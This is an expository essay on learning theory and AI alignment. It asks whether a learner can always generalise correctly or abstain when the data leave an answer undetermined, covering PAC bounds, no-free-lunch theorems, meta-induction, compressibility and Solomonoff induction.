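# Can a learning algorithm always generalise correctly or know when it does not know?

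## What is being asked of a learner

In machine learning, a learner is an algorithm that takes labelled examples and returns predictions for new inputs. Given ten thousand photographs of house cats labelled "cat" and ten thousand of dogs labelled "not a cat", it returns a classifier, a program that assigns one of the two labels to any new photograph. Generalisation means labelling new photographs correctly. The examples are a small fraction of all the photographs anyone could take, so they do not determine the correct label for some pictures.

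A classifier trained on photographs in which every cat is a house cat may later be shown a lynx. People know that a lynx is a kind of cat from experience the classifier never had. The training photographs fit the rule "any feline is a cat" and the rule "only a small domestic feline is a cat" equally well, but the two rules give the lynx different labels. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, uses this example and proposes that the classifier should output "This is ambiguous". A person could then step in, or collect the kind of picture that the training set lacked.

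On every new input, the learner must either give the correct answer or flag that the data do not settle it. Papers describe this flagging as abstaining, rejecting the input, or outputting "I don't know" or the symbol ⊥.

A learner can answer every input by guessing, or avoid every mistake by always abstaining, so either requirement is trivial without the other. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) include both in their definition. They call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces outputs "Yes" only on true instances of a concept and "No" only on non-instances. They point out that an algorithm can meet this condition without looking at a single example, by producing a program that always outputs "I don't know". They therefore add a second condition, usefulness, which requires that, with high probability, the program abstains on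 no more than a small share of inputs. They give the example of the American tax category of a dependent. A program may abstain on an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died, because such a case almost never comes up, but it may not misclassify her.

A useful guarantee must bound both the wrong answers and the abstentions. Abstention is usually measured by coverage, the share of inputs that the learner answers.

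### Thresholds on a line

In a simple example, a substance is solid below some unknown temperature and liquid at or above it. The input is a temperature and the label is "solid" or "liquid". The target function is the true rule, which gives each input its correct label. The hypothesis class is the set of candidate rules that the learner considers, here every rule of the form "solid below *a*, liquid at *a* and above". The true rule has this form, so the target function belongs to the hypothesis class, which makes the setting realizable.

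Suppose the learner receives four readings: solid at 10 and 25 degrees, liquid at 60 and 80. Every threshold above 25 and up to 60 fits all four, and these surviving hypotheses make up the version space. They all give "solid" at 15 degrees and "liquid" at 70, so both inputs lie in the agreement region. They disagree at 40, where a threshold of 30 gives "liquid" and a threshold of 50 gives "solid". If the setting is realizable and the readings are accurate, a learner that answers inside the agreement region and abstains between 25 and 60 cannot be wrong. It is a reliable learner, meaning that its stated assumptions guarantee every prediction it makes.

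How often the learner abstains depends on which temperatures come up. The standard assumption is i.i.d. sampling, which means that every input, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This distribution can be unknown.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, turned this assumption into a general account of what it takes to learn from examples, now known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the modern form, in which a PAC guarantee has two parameters. The accuracy parameter ε is the share of new inputs that the learner may get wrong. The confidence parameter δ is the probability that the guarantee fails because the training sample was unrepresentative. A class of hypotheses is PAC learnable if some learner can achieve any chosen ε and δ from a large enough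 sample, whatever the distribution of inputs and whichever hypothesis in the class is true.

The proof for thresholds uses two stretches of temperatures, one just below the true threshold and one just above it, each with probability ε. If at least one training example lands in each stretch, every surviving threshold lies in one of them and misclassifies at most a share ε of new inputs. A single random example misses a given stretch with probability 1 − ε, and *m* examples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are two stretches, so the chance of failure is at most 2e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ once *m* reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. When ε and δ are both 0.05, 74 examples are enough.

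A PAC learner with 74 readings can pick any surviving threshold and answer everywhere, but up to 5 per cent of its answers may be wrong, and it does not indicate which. The surviving thresholds disagree only within the two stretches. By the same argument, a learner that abstains where they disagree will, with 95 per cent confidence, abstain on at most 10 per cent of new inputs (148 readings would reduce this to 5 per cent). It makes no mistakes. On thresholds, then, a learner can meet the whole demand. Its correctness requires only realizability and accurate labels, and holds even if an adversary chooses the temperatures, but the bound on abstentions requires the i.i.d. assumption.

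Valiant uses an urn of marbles to explain how such a bound can hold for every distribution. If the urn contains at most ten kinds of marble, then after 2,921 random draws there is a more than 99 per cent chance that the kinds already seen account for all but 1 per cent of the marbles. This is true whatever the proportions of each kind, because a kind that has not turned up by then is probably rare, and the guarantee allows rare kinds to be missed.

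Valiant's definition already included part of the two-part demand. It required that the learned program never wrongly output "yes", but allowed it to miss a small share of the true instances. Rivest and Sloan's definition also rules out a wrong "no".

Some hypothesis classes need far more examples than others. For a finite class of |H| hypotheses, ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough, because each bad hypothesis fits all *m* examples with probability at most e^(−εm), and the chance that any of them does is at most the sum of these probabilities. This bound doesn't cover thresholds, which are easy to learn even though there are infinitely many of them. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, works for infinite classes too. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label a single temperature solid or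 liquid, but no threshold labels the cooler of two temperatures liquid and the warmer one solid, so their VC dimension is 1.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that a class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, then for any sample size there is a set of inputs twice as large on which a learner can't infer the labels of one half from those of the other, because every combination of labels fits some rule in the class. They extend the point to explanations in general, writing that "if someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless."

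### Noise and missing data

The melting example has a right answer at every temperature, but many problems don't have a single right answer for every input. Two of the textbook's papayas can have the same colour and softness but taste different, so no rule based only on those features gets every papaya right. The best available rule, the Bayes-optimal predictor, picks the more probable label each time and still makes errors. Noise also breaks the reasoning about version spaces. If a substance melts at 45 degrees but a faulty reading records it as "liquid" at 20, the learner discards the true threshold.

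*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put even odds on whether a coin will land heads or tails and on whether the word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word. The paper also repeats an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or can offer 20 per cent as a best guess from scant data.

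A learner should flag "the data do not settle it" only when it is ignorant of the answer. When the outcome itself is random, the learner can still be completely right by giving the right probability. In MIRI's talk, for example, the correct output for each picture is the probability that a person would label it a cat. Classifiers in practical use often fail to separate ignorance from randomness, because they abstain whenever a mistake looks likely, whatever the cause. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that where labels are noisy, even a perfect classifier of this type has to abstain on some inputs. Abstaining in such cases can be sensible, but training on more data of the same kind would not remove the need for it.

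Whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what one is allowed to change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly when a second is added. In that case, the apparent noise came from a missing measurement. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, and that researchers should state it.

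For the wild cat, what matters is where the data come from. The usual textbook definition treats ignorance as the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition cannot be right in general, using an example with two inputs. All the training examples come from input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at input 1 equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything at input 0. The learner therefore has one bit of uncertainty about the label at input 1, whether it has seen ten training examples or ten billion. This uncertainty is all ignorance and not noise, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. A single labelled example at input 1 would remove it.

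Likewise, another million photographs of house cats and dogs would leave the lynx's label as uncertain as before, while a few labelled wild cats might well settle it. Young also shows that if a small share η of the training data comes from the other region, the learner needs on the order of 1/η examples before its ignorance starts to shrink much. If only one photograph in ten thousand shows a wild cat, a collection of a few hundred is nearly useless. Flagging the particular input is therefore much better than a general request for more data, because it shows people what kind of examples to collect.

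### Why AI safety researchers took it up

Most of statistical learning theory requires only a low error rate. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a page from an online reference work with many entries on AI alignment, argues that this is not enough when the stakes are high, because the inputs a system meets in use do not always resemble its training data and a single wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe. The PAC guarantee addresses neither problem. A classifier that mislabels every wild cat can still satisfy it if wild cats never occur in the distribution to which the guarantee applies.

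In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch of MIRI made the problem the first of eight in a research agenda. They called it inductive ambiguity identification, which means training a system to detect and report cases where the training data leave the classification of a new input badly under-determined. They took the name from an earlier MIRI agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

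They care about this question because it bears on how an AI system might come to pursue what people want. They argue that human values are too complex and context-dependent for anyone to write down, so a system will have to learn them from examples of good and bad outcomes. Eventually it will face a decision that those examples do not cover, and it should then recognise its inexperience and consult a person. They set a strict standard: "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." The system can ask questions during that initial period. They cite a precedent in "knows what it knows" learning, in which the learner may abstain and then receives the answer. A method that is right 95 per cent of the time does not meet this standard, because an error in the remaining 5 per cent could be significant.

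A well-known parable illustrates the problem. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. The researchers then notice that the photographs of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy day, and that the network was telling them apart by brightness.

This almost certainly never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected decades of contradictory retellings. In some, the American tanks were photographed in sunshine; in others, the network is meant to find tanks in a forest but learns to detect the time of day or how the film was developed. Gwern thinks the story probably began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, and that it exaggerates a real problem. In a footnote, Taylor and colleagues give a less dramatic case, which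 they attribute to the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory learned to tell insects apart by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which varied with the day the slides were prepared.

The parable still works as an illustration. Two hypotheses, "tank type" and "brightness", fit every training photograph but give different labels to a bright picture of an American tank. A learner that meets the demand would abstain on that picture and ask for its label, which would rule out one of the two hypotheses.

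But the learner can notice the ambiguity only if its class contains both hypotheses. If the class contains only brightness thresholds, the version space narrows to a thin band of brightness levels, and every hypothesis in it gives the sunlit American tank the same wrong label. Asking about pictures of medium brightness would only locate the wrong boundary more exactly. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers that track their own uncertainty, which depend on having the right variables, and that is hard to achieve in practice. Admitting every conceivable rule to the class doesn't solve the problem. The class would then contain the right rule, but for any new picture it would also contain rules that fit all the training photographs and give the opposite label.

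## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

When there are few possible inputs, counting is enough to show how little a learner can infer if its hypothesis class contains every possible rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use oatmeal as an example. A bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N).

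Suppose a learner knows the labels of five kinds and must predict the other three. The missing labels have eight possible combinations. The table compares a learner that predicts T, T, T with one that predicts T, N, N.

| True labels of the three unseen kinds | Errors of the prediction T, T, T | Errors of the prediction T, N, N |
|---|---|---|
| T, T, T | 0 | 2 |
| T, T, N | 1 | 1 |
| T, N, T | 1 | 1 |
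| T, N, N | 2 | 0 |
| N, T, T | 1 | 3 |
| N, T, N | 2 | 2 |
| N, N, T | 2 | 2 |
| N, N, N | 3 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 12 errors over eight rows, an average of 1.5. Any other set of three predictions gives the same total, because each prediction is wrong in four of the eight rows. The five known labels make no difference. Even if all five kinds were tasty, predicting that the other three are tasty would do no better on average than predicting that they are not. Either way, there are no errors in one row, one error in three rows, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last.

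### Two theorems

David Wolpert proved the general result in the 1990s. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) uses off-training-set error, which counts only mistakes on inputs outside the training set. This error, averaged uniformly over all target functions, is the same for every learning algorithm. With two labels, the average is one half, the same as random guessing. An algorithm that does better than guessing on some targets therefore does worse than guessing on others, which is why the result is called a "no free lunch" theorem.

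To see why, take any unseen input. For every target function, there is another that gives this input the opposite label and agrees with it everywhere else. Both functions produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction for both, and that prediction is correct for exactly one of them.

The theorem holds for zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, but not for every way of scoring predictions. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that some algorithms do have an advantage under quadratic loss, where the learner predicts a number between 0 and 1 and the loss is its squared distance from the true label. If the labels 0 and 1 are equally likely, predicting either one gives an average loss of 1/2, while predicting 0.5 gives 1/4. The best policy across all targets is therefore to ignore the training data and predict 0.5 on every unseen input.

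Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a different theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning*. For any learner on a two-label problem with a training sample smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution over inputs and a noiseless target function for which the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised this theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

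The proof starts with 2*m* equally likely inputs, where *m* is the size of the sample. The sample reveals the labels of at most half of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is wrong on half of the rest, so its expected error is at least 1/4. The expected error must therefore be at least 1/4 on some particular labelling. If *p* is the probability that the error on that labelling is 1/8 or more, the expected error is at most *p* + (1 − *p*)/8, which can reach 1/4 only if *p* is at least 1/7.

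The lower bound on worst-case error rises with the number of possible inputs. If there are at least *k* times as many possible inputs as training examples, some target gives an expected error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2*k*). For example, twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million different inputs. A learner with 10,000 examples has seen less than 1 per cent of them, and on some target its expected error is at least 49.5 per cent.

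Wolpert's theorem is that all learners perform equally well on average over all targets. The textbook theorem is that for every learner there is a target on which it fails and another learner succeeds, such as one that ignores its data and always outputs that target. The textbook theorem does not imply that all learners are equally good, and it does not assume that all targets are equally likely, since the average over labellings is only a step in the proof. Gordon Belot has collected related results for learners that predict sequences.

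Neither theorem contradicts the guarantee for thresholds on a line, because thresholds produce very few labellings. Eight temperatures can be labelled "solid" or "liquid" in 256 ways, but a threshold that labels everything below it "solid" and everything else "liquid" can produce only nine of them. A few readings rule out most of those nine.

### Abstaining when every labelling is possible

The argument about twins applies with little change to learners that may abstain instead of guessing. Wolpert's 1996 paper also discusses such learners, which he calls "punting" algorithms.

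Suppose a learner answers on a fraction *c* of the unseen inputs and abstains on the rest, using the training data in any way to choose where to answer. For every answer it gives, another target fits the same data and makes that answer wrong. Averaged over all labellings, half of its answers are wrong, so it makes errors on *c*/2 of the unseen inputs. In the oatmeal example, a learner that answers on one unseen kind and abstains on the other two makes 0.5 errors on average, rather than the 1.5 it would make by answering on all three, only because it gives a third as many answers.

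Suppose that the learner's expected share of errors on unseen inputs must be at most ε under every labelling. Its average share of errors over all labellings is then also at most ε. This average equals *C*/2, where *C* is the learner's coverage of unseen inputs averaged over labellings and training samples, so *C* ≤ 2ε. A learner that may err on 5 per cent of unseen inputs can therefore answer at most 10 per cent of them on average. A learner that may never err must abstain on all of them, and its agreement region contains only the inputs whose labels it already has.

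Since the limit applies to average coverage, a learner can still do very well on particular labellings. Suppose the five known kinds of oatmeal are picked at random, and the learner answers only if all five have the same label, which it then gives to the other three. If all eight kinds are tasty, it always answers and is always right. If exactly one kind is not tasty, there is a 3/8 chance that it is among the unseen three, and the learner then mislabels it. On average, the learner mislabels 1/8 of the unseen kinds. It can see five tasty kinds in either case, so it can't tell when it should not answer. Its coverage averaged over all 256 labellings is only 1/16, because five labels rarely all match.

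Abstention is useful only to a learner that has some reason to expect a pattern. Without that reason, the learner cannot tell which of its answers are more likely to be right.

### Does the average over all targets matter?

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) concludes that no learning algorithm is better than another unless one makes an assumption about the targets. His main example is cross-validation, the standard way to choose between algorithms. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the held-back part. Wolpert compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all targets, the two methods perform equally well.

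In the oatmeal example, anti-cross-validation can do better than cross-validation. Suppose one candidate algorithm predicts the more common label in its data for every unseen kind, and the other predicts the less common label. If the five known kinds are tasty and the other three are not, cross-validation picks the first candidate and gets all three wrong. Anti-cross-validation picks the second and gets all three right. Wolpert concedes that such targets are hard to construct in general, and that hardly any scientist would use anti-cross-validation. He thinks scientists are relying on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

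Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the uniform average. If every labelling is equally likely, then no number of examples changes the odds of any label for a new input, so using this average means assuming that learning is impossible. Given that assumption, all algorithms can be expected to tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has to justify the average and has not done so.

Wolpert replies that he uses the average only as a mathematical tool and does not believe that the world is uniform. He argues that anyone who objects that the world isn't uniform must also say which kind of non-uniform distribution holds, because some favour cross-validation and others favour its opposite. He also proves that the algorithms tie again when averaged over all possible distributions of targets. This second average adds little because, by symmetry, it gives every target the same weight as before. Sterkenburg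 and Grünwald object to it for the same reason.

The claim that "all algorithms are equivalent" does seem to need a premise that Wolpert has not defended. But this doesn't help a learner that must be correct on every input, because a guarantee that covers every labelling fails if a single labelling breaks it, however improbable. The textbook theorem and the limit on abstention therefore both hold without any assumption about which targets are likely.

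### Justification relative to a model

In the no-free-lunch theorems, a learning algorithm turns data into predictions and uses nothing else. Sterkenburg and Grünwald base their own proposal on the observation that many standard algorithms also need the user to supply a model, such as a hypothesis class. A Bayesian learner likewise needs a prior, a set of initial probabilities for the hypotheses. It makes sense to ask whether such an algorithm does as well as possible with the model it receives.

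Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training data, passes this test. If the class contains |H| hypotheses and the *n* examples are i.i.d., its expected error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the class by at most √(ln|H|/(2*n*)). With a million hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this bound is 2.6 percentage points. Picking the hypothesis with the most training errors instead gives an expected error within the same bound of the worst hypothesis's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider it an aberration to call these two algorithms equally justified, and prove a similar bound in favour of cross-validation.

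These bounds hold for every target, but they are compatible with Wolpert's tie because, when the labels are random, the best and the worst hypothesis in a class of moderate size both have an error close to one half. One algorithm still tends towards the best hypothesis and the other towards the worst, but their errors are almost equal. The difference between errors on all inputs and errors on unseen inputs doesn't reconcile the two results. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, the two error rates differ by less than about one in a million.

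Wolpert also objects that bounds of this type hold the target fixed and average over training sets, whereas a learner has one training set and does not know the target. Suppose a rule labels 100 held-out examples correctly. The bounds rely on the fact that a rule with a 50% error rate would almost never do this. But if all labels were coin flips, a rule that did it would have been lucky, and would still have an even chance of being wrong on the next unseen input. Trusting the rule therefore depends on a very reasonable assumption about the target, that its labels aren't coin flips.

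The guarantee that Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend requires i.i.d. examples and a class that contains a good hypothesis. If every hypothesis in the class mislabels 40 per cent of inputs, so will the one that empirical risk minimisation selects. Even with a good class, the guarantee bounds only the average error, as a PAC guarantee does.

It also leaves open where the class comes from. A program could choose the class by looking at the data, but the program and the learner would together form a single algorithm that runs on data alone, so the theorems would apply to the combination. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the more general point that any procedure for deciding whether a model is adequate is itself a choice that needs justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying each choice in turn soon leads beyond machine learning to David Hume's problem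 of induction. Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, given that the past success of this expectation is evidence only for someone who already holds it.

### Copying the best predictor so far

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz believes he can solve Hume's problem of induction without assuming anything about the world. He proposes meta-induction, which applies induction to methods of prediction instead of events. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) describes a game in which several methods predict the next event and each receives a score after the event. The methods may be scientific models, blind guessers or supposed clairvoyants. The meta-inductivist sees their predictions and track records before making its own prediction.

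The simplest meta-inductivist copies whichever method has done best so far. An adversary can push its success rate down to zero with methods that begin to fail as soon as it copies them. Schurz therefore recommends a meta-inductivist that predicts a weighted average of the methods' predictions. A method's weight grows with its success and falls towards zero if it keeps doing worse than the meta-inductivist.

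Machine learning researchers had already proved theorems about such weighted averages in work on prediction with expert advice. With *m* methods and *n* rounds, the meta-inductivist's success rate is at most 1.77·√(ln *m*/*n*) below the best method's. For ten methods, this bound is about 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and less than one point after 100,000. It holds for every sequence of events, even one that an adversary designs, if the score is of a suitable kind (such as the distance between prediction and event) and intermediate predictions like 0.7 are allowed.

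Unusually, this guarantee holds in every setting, but it is only a guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best available method, which may be useless. Schurz distinguishes optimality from reliability and says that only optimality can be justified prior to all experience, since a method can be "the best of a bad lot". He then argues that ordinary inductive methods have had the best track record, which gives the meta-inductivist a reason to keep following them.

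Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts the mathematics but disputes its importance. Averaged over all sequences of yes-or-no events, the meta-inductivist scores one half in each round, like every other method. Its advantage appears only in head-to-head comparisons, where it never falls far behind any method it follows, although each of those methods may fall far behind it. Two algorithms can differ in this way and still have the same average if one offsets a few large defeats with many narrow wins. Wolpert sees no reason here to prefer either algorithm under standard Bayesian decision theory, which ranks options by their expected results. A year earlier, however, he had speculated that such head-to-head differences might eventually explain why people are right to use cross-validation.

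Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that Wolpert's average again implicitly assumes a uniform prior. Over an infinite future, this prior gives a total probability of zero to the sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run. These sequences are uncountably many, and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance of success. Schurz accepts meta-induction's small shortfall in the short run in return for protection against large losses.

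Schurz has the stronger argument if the question is which strategy to adopt when nothing is known about the future. A person who can't assign probabilities to sequences has good reason to care about the worst case. But meta-induction offers little to a learner that has to know when it does not know. One can add to the pool a method that always answers 0.5, and the meta-inductivist will drift towards that answer when nothing else works. But it finds out that nothing else works by making errors, and it needs to learn the truth after every round. The bound also applies to its cumulative score, so any particular prediction can still be wrong.

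### Compressible data

A more empirical reply is that the targets people care about are nothing like a random labelling. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

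An average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones. Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random and the dataset is large enough, with high probability no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing, even on the data it was trained on.

By contrast, when the team used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real data, including several tables and two standard collections of small photographs, the result was in most cases far shorter than a plain list of the labels. They also found that networks favour simple patterns even in domains they were not designed for. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained an image-recognition network on these images. The network predicted well even though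 the images had no spatial structure.

Language models showed a similar bias towards simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + *i*) × *i*, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 gave to each sequence. This probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and the larger versions gave simple sequences a higher probability than the smaller ones did. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, with random weights, tended to produce simple sequences.

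This evidence helps with a problem that Sterkenburg and Grünwald leave open. Neural networks can represent almost any function, so the hypothesis class alone doesn't explain why they generalise, but a preference for simple functions within that class might. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound that loosens as the program expressing a hypothesis gets longer. If the program has *K* bits and there are *n* training examples, then with probability 1 − δ the hypothesis's true error exceeds its training error by at most √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2*n*)). For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 5.9 percentage points.

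The bound holds for every target if the examples are i.i.d., but it is informative only if some short hypothesis fits the data. A learner can check whether it has found one. If the labels are random, it will find none, and the bound will be too weak to support a claim of success. The compressibility reply therefore has an advantage over merely assuming that the world is simple. However, the bound still covers only average error on data from the same distribution as the examples.

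Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems have no direct relevance to building real models. Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument of this type, based on the preference for short programs used in Solomonoff prediction. He replied that the argument assumes a particular distribution of targets and shows that some algorithms do better under it, which the theorems allow. Both sides can be right. The world may well be compressible enough for one algorithm to learn most of what people want it to learn, but that would be a fact about the world that no theorem proves.

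Compressibility also helps less on the inputs where a learner most needs to abstain. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish their subject from failures on adversarial inputs and on inputs from a new distribution. In the parable of the tanks, "brightness" takes far fewer bits to describe than "tank type". A learner that favours short programs would therefore classify by brightness and confidently mislabel an American tank in the sun.

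## Universal learners that cannot tell when they have succeeded

No learner can do well on every possible labelling, but most labellings follow no rule. A more reasonable aim is to do well in every world whose rule a computer program could carry out. This class is still very wide, because it includes every theory from which people can calculate a prediction. Researchers who study such wide classes usually guarantee only that the learner will eventually succeed, whereas a PAC guarantee specifies how many examples are enough.

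Learners with guarantees of this kind exist, but they usually can't tell whether they have succeeded yet. Many classes of worlds allow a learner to succeed but not to know that it has.

Much of the theory concerns a learner that sees a stream of zeros and ones one bit at a time. This loses little generality because classification can be restated as sequence prediction, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. The stream lists each input followed by its label, and the learner has to predict the labels.

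### Converging without noticing

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold asked how a learner could work out the grammar of a language from examples. His learner guesses the whole rule again after each new piece of data. It identifies the rule in the limit if its guesses eventually stop changing and the last one is correct. (A recent variant, language generation in the limit, asks only for new valid sentences and not for the rule.)

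A learner can identify in the limit every stream of bits that contains finitely many 1s by always guessing that only zeros will follow the bits it has seen. On the stream 0100100000…, it changes its guess after the second and fifth bits, and never again. It eventually stops changing its guess on every such stream, because only a 1 can prove it wrong and there are finitely many of them. But it can never tell whether it has seen the last 1, since another could follow even after a million zeros. Gold noted that such a learner must keep processing data forever, because the next item might force it to change its guess.

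He also described a stricter standard, finite identification, in which the learner must eventually stop and announce a single correct answer. It can safely do so only when one hypothesis is left in the version space. Every stream in the class must therefore have a beginning that no other stream in the class shares. The class of streams with finitely many 1s fails this condition, because each beginning has infinitely many continuations in the class. The class of streams with exactly one 1 satisfies it, and the learner can announce its answer as soon as the 1 arrives.

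Lenore and Manuel Blum asked in 1975 what a learner does when the true rule is outside its class. They called a learner reliable if, on any stream, it either converges to a correct rule or keeps changing its guess forever. This is much weaker than Rivest and Sloan's notion of reliability, because the learner may make any number of wrong predictions along the way. The learner that always expects zeros is reliable in the Blums' sense. On the stream 010101…, it changes its guess at every 1, and it would stop only if the 1s stopped, in which case its guess would be right. A learner that reads the first bit and guesses that it will repeat forever is not reliable, because it settles on a false rule for the same stream.

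However, endless indecision gives little warning of failure, because a learner can change its guess a thousand times before settling for good, or keep the same guess for a million steps and then drop it.

In the 1990s Yasuhito Mukouchi and Setsuo Arikawa proposed a type of learner that must identify the truth in the limit if the class contains it. Otherwise, the learner must stop after a finite amount of data and announce that the truth is outside the class. This is possible only if every stream outside the class has a beginning that no stream in the class shares. Three small classes show how a learner can have some of these abilities without others.

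| Streams in the class | Can a learner identify each one in the limit? | Can it announce that it has the right answer? | Can it announce that the truth is outside the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one 1 | Yes | Yes, when the 1 arrives | No, because a stream of endless zeros never rules out a later 1 |
| At most one 1 | Yes | No, because endless zeros never rule out a later 1 | Yes, when a second 1 arrives |
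| Finitely many 1s | Yes | No | No |

Even in the top row, the learner's announcement of success is guaranteed to be correct only under realizability. If a second 1 appears later, the learner has already announced a wrong answer.

If a class is so wide that every finite string of bits has several continuations in it, no amount of data can single out one of them or show that the true stream is outside the class. The class of all streams that a program can generate has this property, so a learner for it, if there were one, could never announce success or failure.

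### Averaging over every program

Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor in 1964 that averages over all programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets it out as follows. List every program that assigns a probability to each finite string of bits, and write μᵢ(*x*) for the probability that program *i* gives to the string *x*. Give each program a weight *w*ᵢ greater than zero, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture then gives *x* the probability

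ξ(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ μᵢ(*x*).

Its predicted probability that a 1 comes next is ξ(*x*1)/ξ(*x*), where *x*1 is the string *x* followed by a 1. This averages the programs' predictions and raises the weight of those that predict well. Solomonoff's weights favour short programs. A program of *K* bits usually gets weight 2^(−*K*), in a language where no program is the beginning of another.

The main guarantee limits how much worse the mixture can predict than a program that gives the true probabilities μ. If that program is *K* bits long, the sum that defines ξ(*x*) includes 2^(−*K*)μ(*x*), so ξ(*x*) is at least that large. A predictor's log loss on each bit is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that bit. Over a whole string *x*, the mixture's total loss is −log₂ ξ(*x*), which exceeds the true program's total loss by at most *K*, however long the string is.

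If the stream follows a fixed pattern, the true program has no loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most *K*. Each time the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, its loss goes up by at least 1, so this can happen at most *K* times. If a 1,000-bit program can generate the pattern, the mixture makes at most 1,000 such bad predictions in an endless stream.

For random sources, Solomonoff proved that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of a 1, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most *K*(ln 2)/2, or about 0.35*K*. This follows from the bound on log loss, because the expected excess loss in each round is at least 2/ln 2 (about 2.9) times the squared difference. With a 1,000-bit program, the expected total is at most about 347, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

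The bits need not be i.i.d., and each may depend on all earlier bits, so the result is far more general than the bound Goldblum and colleagues used. However, the mixture must receive the true bit after every prediction.

Neither bound limits when the errors can happen. A short program can print zeros for the first 2^100 places and ones after that. After a billion zeros, the mixture will assign a probability close to 1 to the next bit being zero, and that probability will be even closer to 1 just before the switch. No one can calculate how many mistakes remain, either. If the mixture has made 40 mistakes, the true program may be 40 bits long or a million, and no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for a pattern from the pattern's beginning.

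Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that Solomonoff's theory arguably solves the problem of formalising the best possible inductive inference. The theory assumes that some program generates the data, but Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the same limits of computability as statisticians. A defender can reply that the bound on excess log loss holds on every stream, including those that no program generates, so the mixture always does nearly as well as each program on its list. If every usable method of prediction is a program, the mixture succeeds wherever any usable method does.

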